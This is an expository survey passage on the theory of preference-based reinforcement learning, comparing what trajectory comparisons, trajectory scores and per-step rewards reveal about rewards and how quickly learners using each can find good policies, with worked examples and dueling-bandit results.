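# Is learning from trajectory comparisons harder than learning from numeric rewards?

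## The kinds of feedback compared and what harder means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner) learns to act by trying things and receiving feedback on the results. In the standard version, the learner receives a number, the reward, after every action and looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person or some other judge instead picks the better of two stretches of behavior. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. A choice between two things carries less information than a number for each, so one would expect learning from choices to be harder. How much harder depends on what exactly the learner observes and how one measures difficulty.

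The practical case for comparisons came before the theory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long, and hid the true reward from the learner. On eight robotics tasks, learning from 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a good reward function. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the learner did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. The paper ends with the hope that learning from preferences will become "no more difficult" than learning from a programmed reward.

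Six years later, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, posed this as a mathematical question. Their answer was mostly no, because a learner can often convert comparisons into approximate reward labels and use them in an existing algorithm. This answer depends on assumptions about where the comparisons come from and on a particular way of measuring difficulty.

### Episodes, policies and value

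Most of the theory concerns tasks that come in episodes with a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon. At each step the learner sees a state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state, possibly at random. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward it collects in an episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lays out the standard setup in full. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and H. The usual goal is to find a policy whose value is within some small ε of the best possible.

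A small example makes this concrete. A courier robot delivers one parcel per episode, in two steps. First it crosses a river by bridge or by tunnel, which brings it to the front or the back of a building. Then it either hands the parcel over at the door or leaves it in a locker. Suppose the bridge is worth 1 and the tunnel 0, and the door is worth 0.5 and the locker 0, whichever side the robot arrives on. The four possible trajectories then have these totals:

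- bridge–door: 1.5
- bridge–locker: 1
- tunnel–door: 0.5
- tunnel–locker: 0

The best policy has value 1.5. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between the bridge and the tunnel, then always goes to the door, has value 1. With two actions per step, two steps give four trajectories, and twenty steps would give more than a million.

### Four kinds of feedback

The richest feedback is per-step rewards. After bridge–locker, for example, the learner sees a 1 and then a 0. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) call this process supervision, a term from work on language models, where the steps are steps of reasoning. They contrast it with outcome supervision, which keeps the same record of the episode but replaces the H rewards with their total.

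That total is a trajectory score. For bridge–locker it is 1, and the learner cannot tell from this episode alone whether the 1 came from the bridge or the locker. The score may also be noisy. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) requires only that it equal the sum of the per-step rewards on average.

A trajectory comparison is weaker again. The learner submits two trajectories and receives one binary answer. In the usual model a hidden reward r lies behind the answers, and Wang, Liu and Jin define the judge, their "comparison oracle", by

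P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)).

Here r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, and the link function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and rises with the difference. When σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), this is the Bradley–Terry model, which most of the literature assumes. In the courier example, a Bradley–Terry judge picks bridge–locker over tunnel–door (a difference of 0.5) about 62% of the time, and bridge–door over tunnel–locker (a difference of 1.5) about 82% of the time. Preferences of this kind are called reward-based or utility-based.

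The formula depends only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories, so adding the same amount to every trajectory's score does not affect the answers. This remains true when the reward is an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory, as in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026). Wang and colleagues also require the learner to have produced both trajectories, arguing that people may be unable to judge artificial ones. Real judges do not fit the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula on short clips but added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make some mistakes no matter how obvious the right answer is.

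The fourth kind, general preferences, doesn't assume a hidden reward. Each pair of trajectories just has a probability that the judge prefers one to the other. A judge might usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that cycle. "Best policy" then loses its ordinary meaning, so theorists look for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomized policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. The data are still one yes or no per question, but the assumption about how the answers arise is weaker.

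### Why scores can stand in for comparisons

A learner that has trajectory scores can make its own comparisons by subtracting one score from the other, applying σ, and tossing a coin with the resulting bias. If the scores are exact, these tosses have the same distribution as the oracle's answers, so any algorithm designed for comparisons runs unchanged on scores. The best score-based learner therefore never needs more trajectories than the best comparison-based one. Likewise, per-step rewards are at least as useful as trajectory scores, because a learner can add them to get the score. Christiano and colleagues derived comparisons from rewards in their experiments, where they ran a synthetic judge alongside the human ones. The synthetic judge looked up the true reward of each clip and picked the clip with the higher reward.

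The argument holds only if the scores are as accurate as the comparisons, and people's scores often are not. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk with 100 people each. Some participants gave numbers, which the researchers converted into comparisons, and the others picked the larger of two items. For distances between cities, the converted numbers gave the wrong order 46% of the time, compared with 17% for direct comparisons. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. The gap was small for rating advertising taglines (31% and 29%, measured as disagreement between participants), but direct comparison was more accurate and faster on all seven tasks. This is probably because people do not compare two things by first scoring each. The mathematical argument alone therefore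 does not determine whether to ask people for scores or comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues fitted one reward model to the true total reward of each clip and another to comparisons between clips. On the robotics tasks, the comparisons worked much better. The researchers' explanation is that the rewards varied a lot in scale, which made the totals hard to fit by regression. The totals held at least as much information as the comparisons, since a learner could have sorted the totals to get the comparisons, so the difference came from the fitting method.

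### What "harder" can mean

Two of the possible measures of difficulty are sample complexity, the number of episodes the learner has to run, and query complexity, the number of questions it puts to the judge. Wang and colleagues count them separately, as do most later papers, because a learner can run many episodes and ask about few of them. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimated that labeling for one Atari game cost more than computing: about $36 for five hours at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day's computing. A result can also be good on one measure and poor on the other. For problems with finitely many states and actions, and comparisons between single steps, Wang and colleagues' algorithm needs exactly as many episodes as the reward-based algorithm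 it builds on. The only increase is in queries, and their bound on those grows with the square of the number of state–action pairs.

Computational difficulty is separate from the number of episodes and queries an algorithm needs. An algorithm may need few of both and still be impossible to run, because choosing the next policy involves an optimization that nobody can solve in reasonable time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is true of many earlier methods with guarantees, even when the number of states is small. Their own method adds random noise to its current estimate of the reward, then calls an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for the perturbed reward, so it is tractable whenever ordinary reinforcement learning is. Its guarantee is somewhat worse. With d features describing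 each trajectory, the bound on lost reward grows as d^1.5, while the best intractable methods have bounds that grow as d.

In the strongest sense of "harder," no amount of data identifies the best policy. Suppose the courier's judge makes no mistakes and always picks the trajectory with the higher total. The learner can then discover only the ranking of the four trajectories. Suppose also that the courier can take a ferry, which leads half the time to the best delivery and half the time to the worst, for an average total of 0.75. Taking the bridge and using the locker is worth 1, so it is better than the ferry. If that trajectory were worth only 0.6, the ferry would be better, but the ranking of the four trajectories would be the same, and so would the judge's answers.

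Language models have a similar problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) proves that training on comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could have become, even if the comparisons are unlimited, error-free and collected during training. But noisy numeric scores are enough to reach the best model, given unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) has a related theorem and explains that comparisons between two responses to the same prompt don't show how much a gain on one prompt is worth against a loss on another.

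### Online and offline learning, upper and lower bounds

In online learning the learner gathers its own data. In the version that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues study, the learner picks two policies each round, runs each once, and may then ask the judge which of the two trajectories is better. One can measure the learner's success by the policy it ends up with, or by regret, the total reward it lost by not always using the best policy. In offline learning the learner receives a fixed set of recorded trajectories and can't collect more. It doesn't have to explore, but it depends on the records covering the situations that a good policy would reach.

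When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Its policy had moved into situations that the early clips did not include.

Theoretical results on any of these measures of difficulty come as bounds. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm needs at most a certain number of episodes on every problem in some class. A lower bound shows that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number of episodes on some problem in the class. To prove that one kind of feedback is harder to learn from than a richer kind, one needs a lower bound for the weaker feedback that exceeds an upper bound for the richer feedback. A large upper bound for comparisons is not enough to show that they are harder, since a better algorithm or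 a better proof might reduce it.

### Two changes at once

Much of the disagreement over whether preferences are harder to learn from arises from contrasting trajectory comparisons with per-step rewards. As a grid of the possibilities shows, these differ in both the form of the feedback (a comparison or a number) and what it covers (a whole trajectory or a single step).

| | The judge gives a number | The judge compares |
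|---|---|---|
| One step | Per-step reward | Which of two state–action pairs is better |
| Whole trajectory | Trajectory score | Trajectory comparison |

Suppose the courier's judge prefers bridge–locker to tunnel–door. Because the feedback is only a comparison, it doesn't show how much better bridge–locker is. Because the judge evaluates whole trajectories, the feedback also doesn't show which step was responsible for the preference. In this example, the preferred trajectory contains the worse choice at the second step, and a numeric score for each of the two trajectories would not have revealed that either.

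Wang and colleagues use the less familiar top right cell of the grid, comparisons of single steps, because standard algorithms need a reward at every step. A method that converts comparisons into rewards can supply these only if the comparisons are about single steps. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the underlying algorithm must already be able to learn from one score per trajectory. Wang and colleagues' finding of little or no added difficulty is therefore about moving from left to right in the grid, from numeric rewards to comparisons.

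Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the two changes separately for learning from recorded data. With per-step rewards, the known lower bound on the number of trajectories grows as H³/ε², where H is the number of steps in an episode. With one score per trajectory, they prove matching upper and lower bounds that grow as H⁴/ε², so losing the per-step rewards increases the number of trajectories needed by roughly a factor of H, or a hundredfold for a hundred-step episode. Their model allows very noisy scores, which can fall anywhere between 0 and H as long as their average is correct. Replacing the scores with Bradley–Terry comparisons keeps the H⁴/ε² growth, up to constants that depend on the comparison model. Those constants are not always small, because a judge's answers become nearly certain, and so less informative,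 when the two trajectories' scores are far apart.

Losing per-step rewards can also increase the number of episodes needed by far more than a factor of H. Chen, Jia and colleagues show this without using comparisons, in problems they construct with only two steps and known transitions. A learner with per-step rewards needs a number of episodes that grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of parameters in the reward, while a learner with one score per trajectory needs exponentially many in d.

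## What comparisons cannot reveal about the reward

Even a learner that could ask unlimited questions about every pair of trajectories would not recover the reward exactly, because several different rewards produce the same answers. Often these rewards all have the same best policy, so the ambiguity is harmless. But sometimes two rewards that fit every answer have best policies that take opposite actions.

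### Rewards that produce the same answers

The simplest ambiguity is a constant added to every trajectory's reward, which does not change the answer to any comparison. It also does not affect how policies rank, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. Wang and colleagues account for this constant by including an unknown offset in their class of candidate rewards.

Adding a constant to the reward matters more when it applies to each step and episodes can end early. Adding 1 to every step's reward then favors long episodes, so a robot that ought to finish quickly may score better by taking longer. If the judge compares only segments of equal length, the answers are the same with or without the extra 1, though pairs of unequal length would reveal it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that certain pairs of segments help with this problem.

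Moving reward between steps creates a less obvious ambiguity. The courier earns 1 for taking the bridge, which leads to the front of the building, and 0.5 for delivering to the door. Suppose instead that the crossing earned nothing and that, at the front of the building, delivering to the door earned 1.5 and delivering to the locker earned 1, with the rewards at the back unchanged. The four trajectories would have the same totals as before, so neither comparisons nor trajectory scores could distinguish the two reward functions.

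This is an example of potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potentials cancel along a trajectory because the amount added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so only the potentials at the start and end remain. If every trajectory starts at potential k and ends at potential zero, all totals fall by k. In the courier example, the potential is −1 at the front of the building and 0 everywhere else. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment.

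Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that little else remains hidden if the judge follows a known Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, the learner can determine the reward up to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, plus arbitrary values for steps that no trajectory reaches. With exact trajectory scores the result is the same, except that the starting potential must be zero. In this model, then, the only thing that unlimited comparisons miss and exact scores reveal is one constant. The reward's division among steps stays hidden from both. (In language models, it becomes a question of which tokens earned a response its reward.)

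Their theorems concern tasks that never end, with later rewards discounted. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of shaping for tasks with a fixed number of steps, in which the potentials may differ from step to step and must be zero after the last. Its learner watches an expert instead of asking a judge, and shaping is again the main ambiguity in the reward.

Comparing shorter pieces of trajectories reveals more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues show that if the judge compares pieces of any length, including a single step against an empty piece, Bradley–Terry answers determine the reward of every possible step. A learner doesn't need this information to find the best policy in the environment where it asked its questions. It matters more if the learner later moves to an environment where it can reach steps that were previously unreachable. Without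 it, the learner's reward for those steps reflects the learning algorithm's defaults rather than the judge's answers.

A judge may also have several objectives in mind, such as speed and safety. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge answer that two trajectories are incomparable, and fit a separate hidden reward to each objective. With two objectives, even unlimited answers don't determine which is which or how sharply they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many mixtures of the objectives fit the answers equally well. The answers still determine the sum of the objectives, so a learner can find the policy that is best for the sum.

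### A judge who never errs

The harmful ambiguity is in how much rewards differ. The table below shows which changes to the reward cannot be detected from each kind of feedback, even with unlimited data.

| Change to the reward | Exact trajectory scores | Bradley–Terry comparisons, known link | Error-free comparisons | Can the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move reward between steps, keeping totals | Missed | Missed | Missed | No |
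| Add a constant to every total | Detected | Missed | Missed | No |
| Multiply all rewards by a positive number | Detected | Detected | Missed | No |
| Stretch some gaps between totals, keeping their order | Detected | Detected | Often missed | Yes |

Wang and colleagues use the last row to prove that error-free comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. In their example the learner chooses between a safe action, which always leads to state s₂, and a gamble, which leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. The judge always prefers s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₁ to s₃. Two rewards fit these answers perfectly:

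| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Value of the gamble | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25 | Safe |
| Reward B | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 | Gamble |

Each action loses 0.25 under one of the two rewards, which is a sixth of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Choosing between the actions by a coin toss loses 0.125 under both rewards, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss. The same problem arose in the courier's ferry example. A ranking is enough to choose among outcomes that are certain, but the value of a gamble is a weighted average, which depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

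One remedy is to ask the judge to compare the gambles themselves. Knowing whether the judge prefers the 50–50 gamble to s₂ settles the choice between A and B. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons between probability distributions over trajectories determine the reward up to shaping, a positive scale factor and the rewards on unreachable steps, none of which affects the best policy.

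Zhang and Ying (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Sign-SZPO*. They first show how comparing single trajectories can mislead. One policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. Both average 1, but an error-free judge who sees one trajectory from each will prefer the first policy 80% of the time. If the second policy instead earns 2 with probability ε and otherwise draws its reward as before, its average rises to 1 + ε, but it still loses most comparisons when ε is below 3/8.

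Zhang and Ying's algorithm asks the judge to compare batches of D trajectories by average reward. The difference in value that can still mislead the judge shrinks roughly as H/√D. The algorithm doesn't require knowledge of the link function, but it requires a judge who can average rewards over a batch, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may do this badly for large batches.

### Mistakes as a measure of size

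A judge who sometimes errs gives the learner information that a perfect judge does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, so the learner can estimate the difference from how often the judge errs. If the judge prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability p, the reward of s₁ exceeds that of s₂ by ln(p/(1 − p)). Under reward A, the judge would pick s₁ over s₂ about 62% of the time, and under reward B about 73%, so the learner could tell the two rewards apart by asking the same question repeatedly.

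This works only if the learner knows the link function. Wang and colleagues prove as much with another three end states, where the preference probabilities are 0.7 for s₁ over s₂, 0.8 for s₂ over s₃, and 0.903 for s₁ over s₃. Two explanations fit:

- With the logistic link, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. The differences of 0.847, 1.386 and 2.233 give the three probabilities.
- With a piecewise-linear link, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and −0.3. This link starts at one half and rises with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3, then with slope 0.516. The probabilities are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and 0.8 + 0.516 × 0.2 = 0.903.

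The learner again chooses between s₂ for sure, worth 0, and a gamble between s₁ and s₃. The paper's appendix gives the gamble a probability of 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃. This appears to be a slip, because the gamble is then worse than the safe action under both explanations. Swapping the two probabilities produces the disagreement that the proof needs:

| Gamble | Logistic link | Piecewise-linear link |
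|---|---|---|
| As printed: 0.39 on s₁, 0.61 on s₃ | 0.39 × 0.847 − 0.61 × 1.386 = −0.515 | 0.39 × 0.2 − 0.61 × 0.3 = −0.105 |
| Swapped: 0.61 on s₁, 0.39 on s₃ | 0.61 × 0.847 − 0.39 × 1.386 = −0.024 | 0.61 × 0.2 − 0.39 × 0.3 = +0.005 |

With the swap, the safe action is best under the logistic link and the gamble is best under the other link (the appendix also has these reversed). These errors don't change the result that even perfect knowledge of the preference probabilities and the environment is not enough to determine the best action.

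In this example, the two explanations disagree only about gambles with a 60% to 62% chance of s₁, and the wrong choice loses at most about 2% of the difference in reward between the best and worst outcomes. But the example allows only two links. A learner that knows only that the link is increasing can infer little more from the probabilities 0.7 and 0.8 than that the reward gap between s₁ and s₂ is smaller than the gap between s₂ and s₃. Any gamble with a chance of s₁ strictly between 50% and 100% could then be better or worse than the safe action.

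More outcomes can make up for an unknown link. If A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, the two differences in reward are equal, whatever the link. With enough outcomes, a learner can measure larger differences by counting how many of these equal steps they contain. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a version of this for language models, treating each response as a single action. The responses must be varied enough to include reward differences of every size within some range, and small differences to add to them. The preference probabilities then determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and a separate constant for each prompt. Three end states provide too few differences for this method. The argument also requires the same link for every pair, which is a strong assumption about people.

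Wang and colleagues avoid both of their impossibility results by assuming that the link function is known and its slope never falls below a fixed positive number. An error-free judge violates this assumption because its link has zero slope almost everywhere. If the slope is very small but still meets the assumption, learning is slow but possible.

Assuming the wrong link can also hurt in practice. Zhang and Ying tested an earlier method of theirs, which assumes a logistic link, on a simulated running robot. Its average return was 1,734 when the simulated judge used that link and 1,346 when the judge used a linear one. Their link-free method scored 1,589 and 1,542 with the same two judges. Movement in this task is mostly deterministic, and their explanation is that the older method still found the right direction for each update but misjudged the step size.

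*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues more broadly against inferring how much an improvement matters from how often people choose it. Nearly everyone prefers a response with an obvious spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry learner would treat the two improvements as about equally large. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of each pair, so the learner can't observe choice frequencies directly. A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs, but the reward differences it infers still depend on the assumed link between reward and choice probability.

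### What a number would settle

An exact score for s₁ would immediately distinguish reward A from reward B, since it would be either 0.5 or 1. A noisy score with the right average would also distinguish them after enough repetitions, without a link function. The scores must be proportional to the reward, apart from an added constant. Star ratings may not be, because four stars needn't mean twice as good as two.

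For this reason, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum) collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to replace one response with another. Labelers reported that these judgments took 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. The paper proves that such payments are enough to select the best model if they cover every pair of responses to every prompt. A payment still compares two responses, so the useful addition is the size of the difference between them, not an absolute score for each.

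A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. Some advantage was inevitable, since only the first model had trained on payments. Still, the gap suggests that applying the Bradley–Terry formula to choices doesn't recover the amounts people report.

Absolute judgments can also provide information that comparisons don't when judgments of the same response vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's reward as a bell curve with its own mean and spread, and proves that pairwise choices don't determine both. The mean and spread can be calculated from how often the response clears each of two fixed thresholds, because the two frequencies give two equations for the two unknowns.

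### When the environment is deterministic

Both of Wang and colleagues' examples require an option with a random outcome. The problem disappears if the environment is deterministic, every episode starts in the same state, and the learner may use any policy. Each sequence of actions then produces one trajectory, and the best policy is the sequence that produces the top-ranked one. Random policies can't do better, since their value is an average over trajectories. The learner doesn't need to know the link function either, because a preference probability above one half identifies the better trajectory. However, the learner still can't tell from a ranking how much it would lose by settling for the second-best trajectory, which matters when there are too many to search.

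Text generation is usually not this easy case, even though adding a token to a text has no random outcome. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving away from a reference model, and the best policy under such a penalty is random. In the standard case, which Kallus derives as part of a more general result, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, and β = 1. The best policy produces the better one 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if its reward is higher by 3. Error-free comparisons would be identical in the two cases. If developers instead set a fixed limit on how far the model can move from the reference model, the overall scale of the rewards no longer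 matters, but their relative sizes still do.

The size of an improvement also matters when a model can't give its best response to every prompt at once. The impossibility theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* relies on this limitation and doesn't need random transitions. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of two other prompts. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such tradeoffs in a real training run on comparisons and found that the loss rose on 27 of 100 validation examples while the total loss fell. Poor generalization could also explain some of those increases, so the figure doesn't show how often a model must do worse on one prompt to do better on another.

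## How much one comparison tells compared with one numeric rating

The form of the feedback matters with unlimited data only if it leaves the best policy undetermined, but with limited data it also affects how quickly a learner can find that policy. Theorists isolate this effect on speed by shortening the episode to a single decision. Credit then doesn't have to be divided among steps, so the only difference is whether the learner sees a number or a comparison.

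### A single decision, repeated

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner has K options, called arms. In each round it picks an arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends only on the arm. Its regret after T rounds is the reward it has lost compared with picking the best arm every time.

The UCB algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward so far and picks the arm with the highest total. The margin shrinks as the algorithm tries the arm more often. UCB's regret grows as ln T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, where Δ is how far an arm's average reward falls below the best arm's. Small gaps make this sum large because a slightly worse arm takes many tries to rule out. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages near one half, *Tsallis-INF* (2018) derives a lower bound that grows in the same way, so no algorithm that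 works across these problems can improve on UCB by more than a constant factor.

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one the judge prefers. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, study the version where preferences depend on the arms' hidden rewards, u and v. The judge prefers the second arm with probability (1 + v − u)/2, which is a linear link function, and the learner receives the average of u and v. Their main example is a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods and observes which results the user clicks. A learner that picks the best arm twice has no regret in that round but learns nothing from the comparison.

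Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, another does so with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give 0. The judge then prefers the better arm 55% of the time. For the difference between the arms to equal two standard errors, the learner needs about 150 rewards from each arm or about 400 comparisons. If the arms always gave exactly 0.8 and 0.7, one reward from each would be enough, but the learner would still need about 400 comparisons if the judge still preferred the better arm 55% of the time. Numeric rewards and comparisons differ little in bandit theory partly because the theory assumes that the numeric rewards are noisy too.

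### Running a bandit algorithm on comparisons

Treating each pair of arms as a single option, with a win for the first arm as the reward, fails because the pair most likely to produce a win is the best arm against the worst. A successful bandit algorithm would settle on that pair and lose half the gap between the two arms in almost every round. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that the regret of this approach grows in proportion to T.

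Ailon and colleagues avoid the problem by making the bandit algorithm compete against an opponent that also improves. Their method Doubler has three steps:

1. Divide time into epochs of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on.
2. During each epoch, draw the left arm at random from the right arms played in the previous epoch.
3. Restart an ordinary bandit algorithm at the beginning of the epoch and let it choose the right arm. Give it a reward of 1 when that arm wins and 0 when it loses.

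The left arm's distribution stays fixed within an epoch, so the right arm's chance of winning depends only on its own average reward. If the left arms average 0.5, a right arm that averages 0.8 wins 65% of the time and one that averages 0.7 wins 60%. The bandit algorithm is therefore solving an ordinary bandit problem with the same best arm and gaps between arms half as large. The left arms also improve, one epoch later. Wang and colleagues use a fixed opponent in a similar way for tasks with many steps.

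With UCB as the inner algorithm, Doubler's regret grows as (ln T)² instead of ln T. If the inner algorithm's regret grows as a power of T, such as √T, Doubler's regret is larger by only a constant factor. Doubler also works with infinitely many arms, for example when each arm is a point in space and the reward is a linear function of its position.

For a finite number of arms, MultiSBM removes the extra logarithm by keeping a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each arm. The right arm from one round becomes the left arm in the next, and that arm's copy chooses its opponent. As the right arms improve, the best arm appears on the left more often, so its copy soon chooses the opponent in most rounds. This keeps the K copies from producing K times the regret. Ailon and colleagues prove that for large enough T, the regret is comparable to UCB's regret with numeric rewards, including its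 dependence on the gaps.

The simplest method from Ailon and colleagues, Sparring, makes two bandit algorithms play each other, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. They tested it on six arms in 16 scenarios, one of which used preference probabilities estimated from a working search engine. Sparring did better than all four alternatives in every scenario, over up to 32,000 rounds. But they could not prove that it would always do well, because each algorithm's rewards depend on what the other is learning.

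The algorithm in *Tsallis-INF* solves this problem. Its guarantee holds even if the average rewards change from round to round, as long as the gaps between arms stay constant. In Sparring, a stronger opponent lowers every arm's chance of winning by the same amount, so the gaps stay at Δ/2. Halving the gaps doubles the main term of each copy's bound, and there are two copies. If one arm is strictly the best, the total is therefore about four times the bound for numeric rewards and grows at the same rate in T.

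| Method | Feedback | Growth of the regret bound in T |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | Numbers | ln T |
| Doubler with UCB | Comparisons | (ln T)² |
| MultiSBM with UCB | Comparisons | ln T |
| Sparring with Tsallis-INF | Comparisons | ln T |

In this model too, a learner with comparisons can't do much better than one with numeric rewards. Just as a learner can turn trajectory scores into comparisons, a learner with numeric rewards can try both arms, use the rewards to generate the comparison result, and run any dueling algorithm. Ailon and colleagues note that the learner's regret is at most twice that of the dueling algorithm. The lower bounds for ordinary bandits therefore also apply to dueling bandits, up to a constant, and the best possible rate in T is the same for both.

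Similar results hold under weaker assumptions. If the hidden rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, the lower bound for both kinds of feedback grows as √(KT). According to *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (2016), Sparring comes within a factor of √(ln K) of this when it uses the standard EXP3 algorithm. General methods that treat each pair of arms as a separate action have bounds that grow as K√T, which is about ten times √(KT) for a hundred arms. Ailon and colleagues also extend MultiSBM to some nonlinear link functions, which affect only terms that grow more slowly than ln T. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends the reduction to preferences without a hidden reward, as long as one arm beats every other.

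### Finding the best setting by comparison

An optician who asks "better or worse?" is searching a continuous range of lenses, so each answer also gives information about similar lenses. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht study this kind of search in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012). The learner looks for the lowest point of an unknown smooth function f of n variables that curves upward in every direction. It can either observe f(x) plus noise or ask which of two points has the lower value.

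Their judge is more reliable when the values are further apart. The probability of a correct answer is at least

1/2 + μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1),

up to some maximum. The exponent κ describes how well the judge handles close calls. If the judge forms a noisy impression of each point, with Gaussian noise, and compares the two impressions, then κ = 2. Halving a small difference then halves the judge's advantage over guessing.

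With κ = 2, the lowest achievable error after T queries shrinks as 1/√T, whether the queries are comparisons or noisy evaluations of f. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as many queries. Jamieson and colleagues reach this rate using only comparisons, with an algorithm that adjusts one variable at a time.

The effect of the number of variables, n, is less clear. The lower bounds for both kinds of feedback scale as √(n/T), while the algorithm's guarantee scales as √(n³/T), ignoring logarithms. The same gap remains when the algorithm gets its comparisons from noisy evaluations, so it doesn't show that comparisons are worse. A learner that observes noisy gradients, which show how f changes in each direction, can achieve an error of 1/T, so in this problem losing gradients increases the error more than replacing values with comparisons does.

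Other values of κ give very different results:

| Judge's advantage over guessing on a small difference g | κ | Error after T comparisons, for fixed n |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | Shrinks at least as fast as exp(−c√T) |
| Proportional to √g | 1.5 | 1/T |
| Proportional to g | 2 | 1/√T |
| Proportional to g² | 3 | 1/T^(1/4) |

A judge would therefore be more useful than noisy numbers if they handled close calls well, and less useful if they handled them badly. The equality at κ = 2 comes from assuming that scores and comparisons are based on the same noisy impressions. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) lists later results for judges who beat guessing by a constant margin and for functions with more complicated shapes.

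### When ratings are noisier than comparisons

Mechanical Turk experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't base their scores and comparisons on the same impressions. For example, when people judged the pitch of piano notes, they made errors in 31% of ratings converted into comparisons and 20% of direct comparisons. The error rates were 46% and 40% for counting spelling mistakes, and 17% and 13% for guessing ages from photographs.

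The rating versions took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as the comparison versions. But these times are for whole tasks, and the comparison versions may have required fewer answers because they showed the items in pairs.

Each comparison carries only one bit, so comparisons may not be the better choice even if their error rate is lower. Shah and colleagues therefore model both kinds of answer. Each item j has a true quality w_j. A rating is w_j plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_r. A comparison of items i and j is the sign of w_i − w_j after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. If n answers cover d items evenly, the average squared error for each item is dσ_r²/n with ratings. With comparisons, it is dσ_c²/n times a factor that depends on the range of qualities and the noise.

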